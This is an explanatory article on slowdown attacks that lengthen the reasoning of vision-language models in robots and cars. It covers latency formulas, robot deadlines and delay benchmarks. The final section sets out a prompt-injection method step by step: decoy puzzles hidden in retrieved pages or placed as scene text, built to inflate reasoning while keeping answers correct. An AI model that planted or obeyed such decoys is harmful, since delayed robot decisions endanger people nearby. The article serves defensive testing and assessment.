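# Slowdown attacks on robots that use vision-language models: how inputs that prolong reasoning delay decisions, and how to test for and limit them

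## How a robot decides with a vision-language model, and why longer reasoning means a later action

A slowdown attack delays a robot's decisions. The attacker supplies an input, or tampers with the robot's model beforehand, to increase latency, the time from the camera image to the model's finished decision. These robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text. Such a model lets a robot follow a spoken request or read a pressure gauge. It generates text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. Many of these models first generate a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem before the answer. The robot waits for the trace to finish, so a longer trace delays its decision.

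### From camera image to motor command

Alpamayo 1, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, is a useful example because Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the separate parts of its published code in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. For each decision, the model takes in sixteen images (the four latest from each of four cameras), a fixed text prompt and a record of the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds. Software cuts the images into small patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then processes the whole input in parallel, a step called prefill, and stores the intermediate results so it doesn't have to recompute them.

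After prefill, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampler picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next round. The model therefore cannot start a token until the previous one exists. The loop ends when the model emits an end signal or the output reaches a maximum length set by the developer. The loop itself does not check whether the trace already contains a good enough answer or how close the car is to the junction.

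The action comes after the reasoning trace. In Alpamayo 1, another network starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it over ten passes, using the stored results from the images, the prompt and the trace. The final sequence has 64 steps of a tenth of a second each, or 6.4 seconds of driving. Other systems use a simpler method, in which the model ends its text with a decision such as "brake" and ordinary software extracts the command. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, tested models in roughly this role, with a prompt that requested a one-sentence driving decision.

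### The latency formula

A simple formula covers most of what follows:

**latency = input-processing time + tokens written / tokens per second**

Input-processing time, which covers image encoding and prefill, barely changes from scene to scene when the cameras and prompt are fixed. The number of tokens the model writes does vary with the scene, and an attacker can exploit this to delay the robot's action.

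Take some invented numbers for illustration: input processing of 0.5 seconds and a writing speed of 15 tokens per second.

- A trace of 30 tokens gives 0.5 + 30/15 = 2.5 seconds.
- A trace of 600 tokens gives 0.5 + 600/15 = 40.5 seconds.

The slowdown ratio, latency under attack divided by latency on the matching clean input, is 16.2. This is lower than the twentyfold increase in tokens because the half second of input processing stays the same.

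The formula fits real systems reasonably well, though it often needs a second fixed term for the time taken to produce the movement. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed Alpamayo 1.5, a later version with ten billion parameters, at 717 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card. In normal operation, writing the trace took 271.7 of those milliseconds, a little over a third, for about 16 tokens at 56.4 tokens per second. If the same model wrote 600 tokens at that speed, writing would take 10.6 seconds, compared with about 0.45 seconds for the other stages.

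Writing speed varies greatly between set-ups. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, reports 70 milliseconds for 40 reasoning tokens, or about 570 tokens per second. At that rate, 600 tokens would take about one second. An assessor therefore needs to know the speed on the robot's hardware, ideally including the speed on unusual text. Li and colleagues cut the writing time to 58.2 milliseconds by having a small draft model propose blocks of tokens for the large model to verify. This works well because driving traces are short and follow a template, so the drafts are usually right. A trace that departs from the template would probably lose part of the speed-up, and would then be slower per token as well as longer.

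The straight line is an approximation in other ways too. Each new token takes slightly longer to generate as the text before it grows, and running the model on a remote server adds network time. In both cases, longer reasoning still delays the robot's action.

### Three robot designs

Whether extra tokens can delay the motors depends on where the written text sits in the system. Robots in 2026 use three main arrangements.

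In robots with **a planner and a separate controller**, the vision-language model writes a plan and other software moves the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 works like this. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model plans tasks of several steps and hands the movement to either the robot's own control interfaces or a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In their demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain* reports that Spot uses the preceding version for inspections.

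Token inflation slows the planner directly and the robot's movements indirectly. While the planner generates its answer, the controller continues with its last instruction, or idles once that instruction is complete. ER 2 can work on the next step while the robot performs the current one, so ordinary thinking time does not hold the robot up. This helps much less when the next instruction is to stop. Hansen and Xu give the example of recognising when to stop pouring coffee, where a late answer would cause a spill.

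**A vision-language-action model that reasons in text before acting** both writes the trace and produces the movement. The Alpamayo models work this way, as does DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model with 2.9 billion parameters. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), DeepThinkVLA writes a few sentences about the objects on the table and the next motion, outputs ten arm movements, then observes the scene again and writes a new text. This design is the most exposed of the three because every batch of movements waits for its own trace.

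Today's cars do not necessarily wait for Alpamayo's reasoning traces. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers, which developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. But NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, from November 2026, as a two-billion-parameter model for in-vehicle hardware. The article's AI-generated summary gives its latency as 160 to 190 milliseconds. In December, NVIDIA (2026) applied Alpamayo to robot navigation more generally.

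Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasoning only when a scene needs it, which saves time on routine roads, so the scene helps determine whether the vehicle has to wait for a reasoning trace. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), treats every such run-time choice about how much to compute as a possible target. An assessor therefore needs to measure latency on scenes that trigger reasoning, because an average over quiet motorway driving would greatly understate the delay.

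**Vision-language-action models with no written reasoning** map images and instructions straight to movements. *DualCoT-VLA* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the robot models π0 and GR00T in this class, and the 68-million-parameter driving policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) probably belongs here too. Token inflation cannot lengthen reasoning that these models don't write, although attacks on other parts of the system, such as the object detector, may still slow the robot. A few of these models, including OpenVLA, write the movements themselves as tokens, one by one (*VLALagBench*, 2026), so it is worth confirming that the software fixes the number of tokens.

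The boundary between the last two designs has started to blur. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, trained a model to write reasoning but prevented its movements from depending on the text of the current step. On tasks that need no memory, the finished model skips the text entirely. On tasks that do, such as counting button presses, it writes a note for later while the arm is already moving, and the next decision waits only if the writing outlasts the movement:

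**latency = time to compute the action + max(0, writing time − movement time)**

On one counting benchmark, writing the note took 93 milliseconds and the movement took 800. Token inflation would therefore have to lengthen the note more than eightfold before it delayed the robot. After that, each extra millisecond of writing would add a millisecond of delay.

Several of these groups also measured how much time written reasoning adds without an attack. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) compares two different robot models, one that reasons in text and one that reasons through visual features. The other rows each compare closely matched versions of one model.

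| Source | Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | simulated driving | 127 ms | 269 ms | 2.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | simulated robot arm | 147 ms | 495 ms | 3.4 |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | driving | 29 ms | 99 ms | 3.4 |
| *VisualThink-VLA* | robot arm | 367 ms | 8,377 ms | 22.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | robot arm | 76 ms | 3,179 ms | 41.7 |

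The ratios vary with the length of the traces and the speed of the software, so no single ratio describes how much reasoning slows a robot. Even a modest slowdown can make a robot late. In the robot-arm test by Lu and colleagues, each batch of movements lasts 250 milliseconds. The version without text has its next batch ready in that time, but the version with text takes 495 milliseconds, so it is late even on a clean input.

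### Overthinking without an attacker

Even without an attack, reasoning models often overthink, writing a much longer trace than the task needs. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports ByteDance research that located where the correct answer first appeared in each trace on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For each of the three models tested, more than half of the correct answers contained further steps after the solution. In one case the model had the right answer after 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 cross-checking and rephrasing it. At the illustrative rate of 15 tokens per second, those extra tokens would delay the answer by about 30 seconds.

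Models keep reasoning after they reach an answer partly because of how software chooses tokens. When the answer is complete, the end signal is only one of several plausible next tokens, and a sampler that picks one token at a time often picks a continuation instead, such as one more check. The ByteDance researchers instead scored whole chains of reasoning by their average probability. The highest-scoring chains were shorter and more accurate, and the end signal consistently ranked first at their ends. So the models could already stop at a sensible place, but the usual sampling methods missed it. Training probably contributes too, since a reward based only on correct final answers doesn't penalize length.

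Longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers either. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, gave answers nearly five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on a 2025 mathematics competition, with comparable accuracy. When the ByteDance team trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer the shorter reasoning chains, its answers on MATH-500 shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141 and its accuracy rose from 91.6 to 93 percent.

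How far this applies to robots depends on the model. A driving model trained on templates of about 16 tokens has little room to produce unnecessary text in normal use. A general-purpose reasoning model installed in a robot has more, and two of the three models that Han and colleagues attacked were of that kind. Some direct evidence from robotics also suggests that the text is often unnecessary when the robot acts. On all four of their benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that movements generated without the current reasoning trace succeeded about as often as those generated after waiting for it. The benefit of reasoning came mostly from training on it and, on memory tasks, from the stored notes as well.

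A robot's decision time varies even without an attack, and some decisions are unusually slow, so a single slow decision is weak evidence of an attack. A tester has to compare matching inputs with and without the suspected trigger, and repeat the comparison enough times to distinguish the trigger's effect from ordinary variation.

### Late decisions and wrong decisions

Most research on attacking machine-learning systems is about making the model give a wrong output, which security researchers call a violation of integrity. A slowdown attack violates availability, because the output may be correct and still arrive too late to use.

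Trinh and colleagues demonstrated an attack on correctness. They let DeepThinkVLA write its reasoning trace, then swapped the names of objects in the trace before the model produced its movements. When told to turn on the stove, the robot arm went for a box of cream cheese. Across ten tasks, these swaps lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points, even though the instruction was unchanged. The altered trace was about as long as the original, so the robot took the wrong action at about the usual time.

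A slowdown attack aims to delay a robot's decision. Han and colleagues count an attack as successful when latency rises past a set multiple of its value on clean inputs, whether or not the driving decision changes. A robot that takes 2.5 seconds to decide to brake and one that takes 40.5 seconds get the same score on an accuracy test. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that a monitor that checks only the quality of outputs can miss the attack. They also distinguish it from the usual denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests. A slowdown attack can work with a single ordinary-looking input, and limits on the number or size of requests do not catch it.

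Attacks that delay decisions are harder to separate from attacks that cause wrong ones in practice than in theory. A decision that was right for the image the model received may be wrong for the scene 40 seconds later, and a reasoning trace that reaches its length limit may end without a decision. The two kinds of attack still need different measurements, because a test for wrong decisions doesn't show whether a robot decides in time.

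Slowdown attacks predate reasoning models. In 2021, researchers described sponge examples, inputs designed to increase a neural network's energy use and running time. Later work targeted models that write text, where an attacker can try to lengthen the output. Attacks in 2025 used decoy problems to make reasoning models write long traces, and Gu and colleagues cite a report that one innocuous-looking prompt made a model generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In July 2026, Han and colleagues extended these attacks to robots using scene text, which is readable words within the camera's view, including on printed signs. To their knowledge, it was the first such attack on robotic systems to work without access to the model's internal parameters.

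## Working out how late a decision can be

A 600-token reasoning trace can ruin one robot's task and make no difference to another's, because robots differ in how long they can wait for a decision. The deadline is the latest moment at which a decision is still useful and safe. The slack is the time between when the decision normally finishes and its deadline, and a slowdown attack makes the robot late only if it adds more delay than the slack. An assessor can estimate the deadline and the slack before running any attack, from the robot's speed, its brakes, how far it can see and how precise its task is.

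### Deadlines from stopping distance

Take a vehicle that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle:

**distance needed = speed × decision time + speed² / (2 × braking)**

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers while it decides, and the second is the distance it covers while it brakes. Human-factors guidance from the National Academies splits a human driver's sight distance in the same way. Solving for the time gives the deadline, counted from the moment the obstacle comes into view:

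**time for the decision = (clear view − speed² / (2 × braking)) / speed**

Suppose a car travels at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) with 60 metres of clear view, and brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Braking takes 16.1 metres. The car covers the other 43.9 metres in about 3.2 seconds at full speed, so it must decide to brake within that time. Any delay in the camera, the network or the brakes leaves less time for the decision.

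The 717 milliseconds that Li and colleagues measured for Alpamayo 1.5 would leave about 2.4 seconds of slack. The model writes 56.4 tokens per second, so an attacker would need nearly 140 extra tokens to use up that slack. The slower hypothetical set-up from the earlier example needs 2.5 seconds for a normal decision and writes 15 tokens per second. It has 0.7 seconds of slack, which ten extra tokens would use up.

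These figures assume that the model starts on a fresh image at the moment the obstacle appears. A model that makes one decision at a time may have just started on an older image. It has to finish that decision before it can process a new image, so the car may wait for almost two full decisions. If an attack slows both, each has to finish within 1.6 seconds, and the allowance for Alpamayo 1.5 falls from nearly 140 extra tokens to just under 50 per decision. An assessor should use this stricter figure unless the software can interrupt a decision under way.

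The result is very sensitive to speed and to clear view:

| Speed | Braking | Clear view | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 m/s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 3.2 s |
| 13.9 m/s | 3.4 m/s² | 60 m | 2.3 s |
| 13.9 m/s | 6 m/s² | 25 m | 0.6 s |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1.3 s |
| 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 0.3 s |

In the third row, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. Alpamayo 1.5 would miss that deadline at its normal speed, even without an attack. The deadline changes during a journey, so an assessor has to pick the scenes the robot must be able to handle.

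The second row uses the gentler braking that road engineers assume. The Texas transport department's design rules allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react (TxDOT, *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance*) and assume braking at 11.2 feet per second squared, or about 3.4 m/s² (TxDOT, *4.11 Sight Distance*). At 50 km/h, a driver therefore needs to see 63 metres ahead. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 2.5 seconds exceeds the reaction time of at least 90 percent of drivers, and normal reactions take about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. A car whose latency exceeds 2.5 seconds reacts more slowly than the driver the road was designed for, so it has to brake harder or drive more slowly to stop within the same distance.

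Missing the deadline by a little can matter a great deal. If the car in the first row starts to brake half a second too late, it has 9.2 metres to brake in instead of 16.1, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). If it starts a full second late, it hits at 12.9 m/s, almost its original speed. Gu and colleagues write that a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian one second late may effectively not have perceived the pedestrian at all, depending on how far ahead it plans and what its fallback is.

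### Deadlines from stability

Stopping distance covers a single decision about a single event. Delay can cause a different problem when the robot corrects itself continuously, as it does when it keeps to a lane or follows a moving hand. In this process, called a feedback loop, the robot repeatedly measures its error and corrects for it. If the delay is long, the error has changed by the time the robot corrects for it. A robot keeping to a lane, for example, continues steering left after it has crossed the centre of its lane, then steers too far to the right, and in a bad case each swing is wider than the last.

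Control engineers use two properties of a control loop to estimate how much delay it can tolerate. When a disturbance pushes the robot back and forth at a steady rhythm, the loop corrects strongly if the rhythm is slow and weakly if it is very fast. The **crossover frequency** is the rhythm at which a disturbance comes back round the loop at its original size. It is a fair measure of how quickly the loop corrects errors. The correction also lags behind the disturbance. If it lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, it pushes in the same direction as the error and adds to it. The **phase margin** is how much more lag, in degrees, the loop can take at the crossover frequency before the total reaches 180 degrees.

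A fixed delay adds lag in proportion to the frequency, so the longest extra delay that the loop tolerates is

**maximum added delay = phase margin / crossover frequency**

with the phase margin in radians and the frequency in radians per second. The formula is in Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, which also gives 30 degrees as a usual minimum for the phase margin. A loop with a margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover of 2 radians per second, about one cycle every three seconds, tolerates 0.39 seconds of added delay. With the same margin and a crossover of 10 radians per second, it tolerates 0.08 seconds.

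So a loop that reacts faster tolerates less delay. In an exercise from the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, making the controller correct ten times as strongly cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.3. Delay also degrades a loop's performance well before it makes the loop unstable. The textbook's rule of thumb is to keep the crossover frequency below 1 divided by the delay. A loop that contains a 2.5-second decision should therefore have a crossover below 0.4 radians per second. One that contains the 40.5-second decision from the earlier example should stay below 0.025, which means correcting errors over roughly 40 seconds or more.

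The formula assumes a constant delay and a linear loop. An attacked model's latency may jump from one decision to the next, so the result is a screening estimate that needs to be checked by deliberately adding delay to the robot's decisions in a test. In a linear loop, the delays of the camera, network, model and motors add up. The formula gives the additional delay allowed beyond what the engineers included when they computed the phase margin.

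### Outdated goals and unstable loops

Most robots with a planner and a separate controller won't start to oscillate when the planner slows down. The controller runs its own feedback loop, reading joint angles or wheel speeds many times a second and correcting them. The vision-language model sits outside that loop and supplies the goal, such as a gripper position. A late goal doesn't change the loop's phase margin, so the robot moves smoothly and accurately to the old goal. That goal may be out of date by then, and the error is roughly the speed of whatever moved multiplied by the latency.

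The planner's delay enters a feedback loop when the planner corrects the results of its own earlier output while the robot keeps moving. The clearest case is a robot that a vision-language-action model steers directly from camera images. A planner can also create the problem if it gives commands such as "turn left at this rate", because the robot keeps following them until the next command arrives. With a target position, the robot would stop when it got there.

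Suppose a delivery robot turns towards the middle of a corridor at a rate proportional to its heading error, so that an error of one radian produces a turn of one radian per second. This control loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees and a crossover of 1 radian per second, so it stays stable with up to 1.57 seconds of delay. Holding each command until the next one arrives adds about half a decision interval of delay, which lowers the tolerable latency to about one second. The robot would settle in the corridor with a latency of 0.7 seconds but swing from wall to wall with 2.5 seconds.

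A robot that stands still while it computes avoids this, because its position is the same when the decision arrives as when the camera took the image. Its surroundings can still change in the meantime, and stopping to compute makes the robot slower.

### What imposed delays do to a robot arm

*VLALagBench*, from November 2026, measures how such delays affect robot arms' performance. The researchers added delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds in 50-millisecond steps. The experiments involved no attacker and no tampering with the models' outputs, so the results show how latency affects a task but not how easily someone could cause it.

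The benchmark has four simulated tasks, each with a moving target:

- dropping a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket
- setting a bowl down on a moving plate
- picking a bowl up from a moving cabinet
- pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet

The vision-language-action models π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 attempted the tasks. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts. In synchronous execution, the basic arrangement, the arm carries out five small actions lasting 250 milliseconds in total, then holds still while the model computes the next batch.

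With targets moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success at setting down a bowl from 71.5 to 40.5 percent. Its success at picking one up fell much less, from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. When the targets hardly moved, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed success by only a few percentage points. The researchers gave the arm extra time to make up for its pauses, so none of these losses come from running out of time. The losses would probably be larger in a factory with a fixed cycle time.

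Part of the loss comes from outdated observations. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the centre of the plate. Even with no delay, the arm acts on images that are 100 milliseconds old on average, because it carries out five actions for every image. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles that average, and the last action in each batch then relies on an image 300 milliseconds old. In that time the plate moves 3 centimetres, which is the entire tolerance. The basket allows more error because its opening is 12.2 centimetres wide.

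Pauses account for the rest. The three models learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and π0.5 moves its hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target moves. With a delay of 200 milliseconds per batch, the hand approached the basket 34 percent more slowly on average, so the arm fell behind. Pauses affect drawer opening the most, because the hand has to move with the cabinet while it pulls.

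*VLALagBench* turns both effects into one number that an assessor can use, an equivalent speed for the target:

**equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + a × relative increase in image age + b × pause time / moving time)**

The constants a and b are measured for each model and task. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, they are 0.33 and 0.32. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the age of the images (a relative increase of 1) and adds 0.4 milliseconds of pause for each millisecond of movement, so the multiplier is 1 + (0.33 × 1) + (0.32 × 0.4), or about 1.46. The delayed arm does about as well with a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second as an undelayed arm would with one moving at 0.146 metres per second. For the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so almost all the penalty comes from the pauses.

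The formula predicted π0.5's success rate at delays left out of the fitting with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It predicted poorly in some cases for GR00T N1.7, which often failed when the target started from an unfamiliar position, even without a delay. No data support the formula beyond 250 milliseconds, and an attack that prolongs reasoning may add many seconds.

Training on moving objects did not remove the sensitivity to delay. The researchers repeated two of the tasks in a second simulator with DynamicVLA, a model with such training, to check whether the other models did badly only because their training had not included moving objects. A delay of 240 milliseconds lowered the target speed at which DynamicVLA still succeeded half the time from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second for dropping a can into a box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 for picking one up.

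A physical arm showed the same pattern, though with only five attempts per setting. With MolmoAct2, it picked up a small bag moving at 2 centimetres per second in three of five attempts at a latency of 267 milliseconds, and in none at 467 milliseconds. When the objects stood still, every attempt succeeded at every latency, so testing a robot arm only on stationary objects can hide the effect of delay.

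### Computing while moving

A robot can avoid the pauses through asynchronous execution, which means computing its next batch of actions while it carries out the current one. *VLALagBench* compares two versions. The "lazy" version starts computing just early enough for the new batch to be ready when the current one runs out. The "continuous" version starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends.

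Lazy execution keeps the arm moving, although the images are as old as before. For some tasks, keeping the arm moving is nearly all that matters. With a 200-millisecond delay and the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second, lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 percent and MolmoAct2's from 57 to 92 percent, but GR00T N1.7's by only two percentage points.

With a delay of 50 milliseconds, continuous execution updates the plan at every step, so the arm also gets more recent images on average than in the synchronous arrangement with no delay. Success at setting the bowl on a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second rose from 51.5 to 70 percent. The advantage shrinks as the delay grows, and at 250 milliseconds the two versions are identical.

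Lazy and continuous execution also have drawbacks. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, a synchronous arm requests a new batch about three times a second, a lazy one four times and a continuous one ten times, and the extra requests may be too much for a processor that several robots share. Frequent changes of plan can also make the movement jerky. With the fastest targets, the arm sometimes did better when it stopped to look. At 0.2 metres per second and 200 milliseconds of delay, π0.5 picked up the bowl in 32 percent of attempts with pauses and 24 percent with lazy execution.

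For slowdown attacks, the most important limit is the length of the batch. π0.5 plans ten actions per batch, or half a second of movement. If the arm uses the first five as usual, the other five can cover a delay of 250 milliseconds. After that, the arm has no planned actions left and must pause anyway. Even within the limit, the later actions in a batch are less reliable. At 250 milliseconds, success with a nearly stationary basket fell from 93 to 76 percent under asynchronous execution, while the synchronous arm, which used only the first half of each batch, still succeeded 91 percent of the time.

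Alpamayo 1 plans 6.4 seconds of driving at a time, which would keep a car moving through a decision that takes several seconds. But the car would be following a plan made before the pedestrian stepped out, so the longer plan does not extend the stopping deadline. Asynchronous execution therefore protects a robot against small delays, but when delays are large, its main effect is that the robot acts on old information instead of standing still.

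### Faster decisions can be worse

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Speedup Paradox* that making a robot decide as fast as possible can backfire. They varied how much computation a model spends on each batch of actions, for instance by changing the number of steps it uses to refine a movement. With fewer steps, the model produces a movement sooner, but the movement is rougher.

In one experiment from the June paper, a real arm had to grasp a cube on a conveyor moving at 6.25 centimetres per second. Each trial earned two points if both fingers held the cube and one if a single finger touched it, with 30 trials per setting. The researchers ran it with the latency of a desktop graphics card and then with the longer latency of a small onboard computer:

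| Refinement steps | Score with the fast computer | Score with the slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2 | 20 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| 4 | 48 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| 16 | 50 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

On the slow computer, cutting the steps from 16 to 4 raised the score from 26 to 45, because the fresher information made up for the rougher movement. Cutting further ruined the grasp on both computers. With a stationary cube there was no deadline, and rough movements could waste time. On the fast computer, the arm took about 20 percent longer to finish with one step than with ten, even though each computation was shorter.

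The balance between delay and computation differs sharply between tasks. In a simple simulated grasping task, the success rate fell from 97 to 22 percent when Wang and colleagues added 33 milliseconds of delay. In a simulated running task, twice that delay lowered performance by only five points, but reducing the computation to one step lowered it by 13.

These experiments varied refinement steps and involved no written reasoning, so their best settings do not apply to reasoning tokens. The trade-off between delay and decision quality probably does, and it complicates the use of deadlines. A model that cuts its reasoning short to meet a deadline may decide poorly. A robot tuned to the best compromise on its own hardware already uses some of its spare time to make better decisions. Useless reasoning added by an attacker delays it past that compromise without improving its decisions.

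### Typical deadlines for three robots

The estimates below use round numbers for illustration. They measure time from the moment the robot could first see what it has to respond to, and they exclude camera and motor delays.

| Robot and task | Assumptions | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopping for an obstacle | 13.9 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², 60 m of view | 3.2 s |
| Arm aiming at a moving item | item at 0.1 m/s, 3 cm tolerance | at most 0.3 s |
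| Arm catching an item before it passes | 30 cm of reachable belt at 0.05 m/s, 4 s to move | 2 s |
| Indoor robot stopping for a standing person | 0.5 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², 2 m of view | 3.8 s |
| Indoor robot stopping for a walking person | as above, person approaching at 1.2 m/s | 0.75 s |

The car's deadline varies the most, from several seconds on an open street to less than one second beside a row of parked vans. An assessor should calculate it for the shortest sight distance the car will encounter at each speed.

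**The arm at a conveyor** has two deadlines. The aiming deadline is at most the tolerance divided by the belt's speed, because ordinary aiming errors use up part of the tolerance. In *VLALagBench*, a delay of just 100 milliseconds nearly halved success at the same speed and tolerance. The engineers can largely remove this deadline by measuring the belt's speed and having the controller shift the target along with it. That leaves the second deadline, which is the time until the item moves out of reach minus the time the arm needs to move. If the decision comes later than that, the arm usually misses the item, and the line may stop.

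**The slow indoor robot** is the safest of the three around stationary obstacles, because it needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop. If a person is walking towards it, it has less than a second to decide, about a quarter of the time the car has on an open street. The gap closes at 1.7 metres per second while the robot decides, and the person covers another 60 centimetres while it brakes. If a separate proximity sensor stops the robot for people, the model only has to decide in time for its errand, such as choosing the right corridor or calling a lift, and even a 40-second decision would mostly just delay that errand.

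## Testing with text: instructions, web pages and documents

A robot with two seconds of slack is at risk only if somebody can make its model write for more than two extra seconds. An assessor can start with a list of the routes to the model:

| Route | Who could use it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or typed instructions | the user, or anyone whose orders the robot accepts | an account, or a voice within range of the microphone |
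| Retrieved documents and tool results | anyone who can edit a web page, email, work order or database entry that the robot's software reads | write access to the source, but no contact with the robot |
| Scene text | anyone who can put readable words in front of the camera | physical access to a place the robot passes |
| Altered sensor data | someone who can place a specially designed pattern in view, or tamper with the data on its way to the model | usually the model's internal parameters, or a similar model to practise on |
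| The model's training | a supplier of training data, or someone who can change the model file | access before delivery or during an update |

Gu and colleagues also list shared servers as targets. If the robot's model runs on a server that other customers use, those customers' requests can delay the robot even if its own model receives no unusual input.

The first two routes carry text directly to the model. A household robot that takes spoken requests and looks things up online is exposed to both. Because Alpamayo 1 receives a fixed text prompt, an outsider's words can reach it only through its cameras.

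### Decoy puzzles in retrieved documents

Early in 2025, OpenAI researchers described a weakness they called nerd sniping. A reasoning model can get stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker can lead it into them. According to The Decoder's *"Nerd sniping" and "think less" attacks emerge*, the team found the weakness while testing o1-preview and o1-mini.

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed how to exploit this weakness through material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The attacker hides an irrelevant puzzle as a decoy in a web page or document. When a user later asks an ordinary question and the software fetches the page, the model works through the puzzle in its reasoning trace before answering the question correctly. The answer looks normal to the user but takes a long time.

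The attack has four steps. First, the attacker picks a type of puzzle. How hard a puzzle is for people is a poor guide to how much models will write. Sudokus took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models write most when a task has many small steps they can check, because each check may send them back to an earlier step. Second, a language model writes variants of the puzzle, and the attacker keeps those that produce the longest reasoning traces. Third, the attacker adds instructions that give the model a reason to solve the puzzle but keep the puzzle out of the answer. Finally, the attacker inserts the result into a page, either as a general version that fits any page or as a version tailored to the subject of one page.

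The third step can fail. With one set of instructions, the model described the request as unusual and ignored the puzzle. With another, the puzzle was so complex that the model assumed a result instead of working it out.

In the largest test, nine models answered 100 questions each from FreshQA (general knowledge, with Wikipedia pages as the source) and SQuAD (questions about a short passage), and 150 from MuSR (long stories that need several steps of deduction). The highest overhead was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD with the general version of the decoy, where its traces grew from about 160 tokens to 7,440. On FreshQA, o1's traces grew only 13-fold, to a similar length of 7,150 tokens. The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's traces across all the datasets, so SQuAD gave the highest ratio mainly because its questions need little reasoning without the decoy.

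The 7.8-fold increase came from the tailored version, also tested on o1, with only five FreshQA questions. Traces grew from 751 to 5,850 tokens. The best general version produced an 18-fold increase on the same questions, so the tailored version's better camouflage comes with a weaker effect. The attack was less effective against some models on some tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1's traces grew 20-fold on SQuAD but by only about a third on one set of MuSR stories.

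Most of these figures are token counts, but one demonstration with ChatGPT measured time. ChatGPT took 11 seconds to answer a question about a clean document and 93 seconds to answer the same question about a document with a decoy.

**Transfer between models** matters because an attacker may not know which model a robot uses. Decoys that Kumar and colleagues tuned on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's traces 12-fold, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys tuned on the smaller o1-mini lengthened o1's traces only 2.9-fold. These tests also used very few questions, so larger tests might rank the decoys differently.

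**The image variant** was much weaker. The researchers added irrelevant detail to pictures, such as extra labels, comparisons or a different art style, and asked GPT-5 simple questions about them. The reasoning trace doubled from 704 to 1,408 tokens for a picture of a cat and grew 2.9-fold for one of an apple. Two pictures are weak evidence, but Alpamayo 1.5 would take about 12 seconds to generate an extra 700 tokens.

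### Why correct answers hide the attack

Kumar and colleagues made keeping the answer unchanged part of the attacker's goal, because a decoy that spoiled the answer would soon attract attention. They largely succeeded, with accuracy changing by ten percentage points or less in 44 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell more often than it rose, but a user who asks one question cannot notice a shift of a few points. Many services also hide the reasoning trace. The Decoder's report adds that people can mistake a long trace for careful analysis, whereas a suspiciously short one is easy to spot.

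A robot's acceptance tests therefore have to record the token count and response time as well as the chosen action. The attack becomes noticeable when the reasoning trace uses up the model's whole output limit because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the caller then pays for an empty response.

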